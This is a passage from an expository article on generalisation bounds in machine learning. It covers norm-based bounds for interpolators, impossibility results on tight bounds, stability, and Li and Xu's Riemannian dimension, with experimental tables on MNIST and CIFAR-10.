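provided that B is at least the norm of the true coefficients. The factor in front tends to 1 as n grows, which is essential. With noise of variance s in the labels, no predictor's test loss can be below s, so a bound that was twice too large could never show that an interpolator comes close to the best possible loss.

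The bound is most useful when a few input directions have most of the variance and very many others each have little. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. An interpolator can fit the noise by using each of them slightly, which takes a norm of about √(sn/T). This norm grows with n, but multiplying it by √(T/n) gives √s, the noise level. The minimum-norm interpolator's test loss is at most about (√s + ‖b‖√(T/n))², where b is the vector of true coefficients. With s = 0.25, ‖b‖ = 1 and T/n = 0.01, this is 0.36, and it approaches 0.25 as T/n falls. A norm that grows with the training set can therefore be part of a correct explanation of generalisation when the labels are noisy.

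The result covers every interpolator with a sufficiently low norm, so it gives better evidence that the norm matters than an analysis of one particular solution would. It relies on knowing that the training error is zero. Koehler and colleagues note that a theorem by Bartlett and Long rules out tight bounds on excess risk that use only the learned function and the sample size n. The proof by Koehler and colleagues covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

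### Why no bound is tight for all data

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, study what any bound could achieve, regardless of how it is proved. They call a bound tight if it is close to the true test error with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every training algorithm and every data distribution. Tightness is a stronger requirement than being non-vacuous in the sense used here, since a bound of 50 per cent on a test error of 2 per cent is non-vacuous but not tight.

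They call a setting over-parameterised when n training examples are too few to learn everything that a class of functions can represent, regardless of the number of weights. The formal definition uses a collection of data distributions. For each distribution, some function in the class labels the data without error. Suppose we pick one of the distributions at random and draw n examples from it. The setting is over-parameterised if every algorithm then has a probability greater than β of a test error of α or more, for chosen values of α and β.

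The main theorem applies when a class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples. In that case, no estimate based only on the training set and the learned function can reliably come within about 12.5 percentage points of the test error for all algorithms and distributions.

Suppose a function class can label 1,000 images in every possible way, and a learned function f fits the labels of the 500 images in the training set. In the first case, f is the true labelling, so its test error over all 1,000 images is zero, and the algorithm returns f whenever f fits the training data. In the second case, the labels of the other 500 images are unrelated to f, which gets about half of them wrong and has a test error of about 25 per cent. Any estimate based only on the training set and f is the same in both cases, so it must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of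 them. A valid upper bound must be at least about 25 per cent in both cases, which makes it loose when the error is zero.

The algorithms in the two cases could return identical weights, so the argument also applies to weight norms. Gastpar and colleagues list bounds based on the path norm, the Fisher-Rao norm, spectral norms and sharpness as arguably covered by the theorem, but accept that others may interpret it differently. Held-out data avoids the problem because it contains new information about the labels, but it can be used only to measure test error, not to explain it.

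### What changes when we know the algorithm

Knowing the algorithm can help a great deal. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, that function's training error is an excellent estimate of its test error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns one part of an over-parameterised class well, and the rest of the class produces similar-looking training sets, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on all distributions.

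For example, suppose each input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the true rule multiplies them by fixed coefficients, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11. Suppose also that the algorithm is biased towards a family of these rules with n free coefficients, where n is less than d. With n training examples, it can usually find a rule in the family that fits, whether or not the true rule belongs to the family. If the true rule does belong, the test error is usually zero. Otherwise the error is 10/11, because any two different rules agree on only one input in 11. The training data look much the same in both cases, so even with full knowledge of the algorithm, any estimate of the test error is off by at least 0.45 with a probability of more than 40 per cent.

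A tight bound must therefore assume something about the data or restrict the algorithm in a way that rules out such cases. The marginal-likelihood bound and the label-dependent kernel measure from earlier sections specify the algorithm, but neither describes how networks of ordinary width train.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, proved that an algorithm has tight bounds if its loss is sufficiently stable, and that certain preferences for some functions over others make an algorithm too unstable to have tight bounds. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) summarises their criterion as low variance in the test error given the training set. In the example with 1,000 images, if both cases are equally likely, the test error has a standard deviation of 12.5 points given the training set.

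Stability means that a small change in the training set has little effect on the loss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes it as probably the only widely used way to prove generalisation bounds besides uniform convergence, and says it can work where uniform convergence does not. The linear problem shows why. If we remove one example from the training set, its margin falls from about 36 to about 4, so the classifier still gets it right. But the most common definition of stability considers the worst possible test input, and the classifier is unstable by that definition because removing the example also changes the prediction for its noise-reversed copy.

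A low norm can still matter in this approach as a rule for choosing among solutions. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the generalisation gap vanishes for deep networks that interpolate with the smallest norm, assuming that part of the network becomes more stable fast enough as n grows.

### Loose bounds can still rank networks

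These theorems limit what a measure can guarantee more than what it can predict. A guarantee has to hold for every distribution that its theorem allows, whereas most ranking experiments use one data set and similar training methods. If three networks have gaps of 2, 3 and 4 per cent and a bound gives them 200, 300 and 400 per cent, the bound is too large to guarantee anything, but it ranks the networks perfectly. Only a ranking across arbitrary distributions is impossible, because every measure has the same value in the two cases with 1,000 images, even though their gaps differ.

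*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* uses the support vector machine, a linear classifier, to explain how a norm can predict test error without causing it. The algorithm picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If a vector w* achieves this margin on all possible data, the learned vector is never longer than w*, and a short w* means the classes are far apart. The learned vector's norm therefore reflects a property of the data that we cannot observe directly. If we double the weights after training, the bound doubles but no prediction changes. The norm is informative only while the same algorithm produces it. This is consistent with the path norm's erratic behaviour when Zhang and Louis changed the optimiser.

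A bound can also be fairly close to the test loss and still rank models in the wrong order. The limiting form of the bound by Koehler and colleagues is the square of the usual norm guarantee. In the previous section's linear model, this limiting form was at most 1.5 times the test loss, but it fell while the risk rose.

### The Riemannian dimension

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure based on the features a network has learned. They fix a probability distribution over networks before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of a trained network is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a random network from this distribution has outputs within ε of the trained network's. The generalisation gap is then at most of order ε + √(dimension/n). Increasing ε raises the first term but also raises p, which lowers the dimension, so we can choose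 the ε that gives the lowest bound.

The probability p is far too small to estimate by sampling, so Li and Xu bound the pointwise dimension with a formula that they call the Riemannian dimension. Let d₀ be the number of inputs and d_l the number of outputs of weight layer l. Leaving out small logarithmic terms, it is

$$D(\varepsilon)=\sum_{l=1}^{L+1}(d_{l-1}+d_l)\;\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r_l}\ln\frac{8R^2\lambda_{l,k}}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

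Here R is proportional to the Frobenius norm of all the weights. The numbers λ_{l,k} are the eigenvalues of FFᵀ, where F contains the inputs to layer l for all n training examples, scaled by how strongly that layer can affect the final output. The effective rank r_l is the number of eigenvalues for which R²λ_{l,k} is at least nε²/2.

The effective rank is small when the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions. Changing the weights in the other directions barely affects the outputs, so the weights don't have to be precise in those directions. Specifying each of the layer's d_l units takes about r_l numbers, which explains the factor d_l. The factor d_{l−1} comes from having to specify which directions matter, since the initial distribution over networks cannot depend on the data.

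Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the features of fresh inputs as well as those of the training inputs. They also prove a version that uses only the training inputs, but it assumes that directions that hardly matter on the training set also hardly matter on fresh data. Whether trained networks satisfy this condition is an open problem. The formula contains no labels, so it has the same value in both cases of the 1,000-image example and cannot be tight for all distributions.

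To test the measure, Li and Xu trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had a common width h. They compared the Riemannian dimension with an older margin bound based on spectral norms:

| Width h | Weights (millions) | Spectral measure (10¹⁵) | Riemannian dimension (10⁷) | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.05% |
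| 128 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.87% |
| 256 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 1.91% |
| 512 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 1.86% |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.15% |
| 2,048 | 35.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.60% |
| 4,096 | 114.9 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 2.10% |

The Riemannian dimension falls with each increase in width, while the spectral measure dips at first and then rises to seven times its minimum. But the bound based on the Riemannian dimension is still vacuous. With 60,000 training images, √(D/n) is between 28 and 33, before adding ε and the constants. Even for the widest network, the dimension would have to be about 800 times smaller to bring this term down to 1. The dimension is also larger than the number of weights at every width except 4,096.

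The experiment also does not show that the measure predicts the gap, which has no clear trend with width. The Riemannian dimension orders 11 of the 21 pairs of networks correctly, as 1/h would, and the spectral measure orders 13, both of which are close to chance.

The design also makes it hard to attribute the decline to the layers that vary. If we multiply each layer's d_{l−1} + d_l by its effective rank and sum over layers, the first three weight layers account for more than 99 per cent of the total at h = 64, and two of those three have the same size in every network. Width has its clearest effect in the later layers, where the features become highly compressed. At h = 4,096, the outputs of the last hidden layer have an effective rank of 14.

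In a second experiment, Li and Xu trained six ResNets with 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, treating them as fully connected networks when computing the measure. The gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 per cent. The Riemannian dimension ordered 13 of the 15 pairs of networks correctly, while predicting that the deeper network has the smaller gap gets 14 right.
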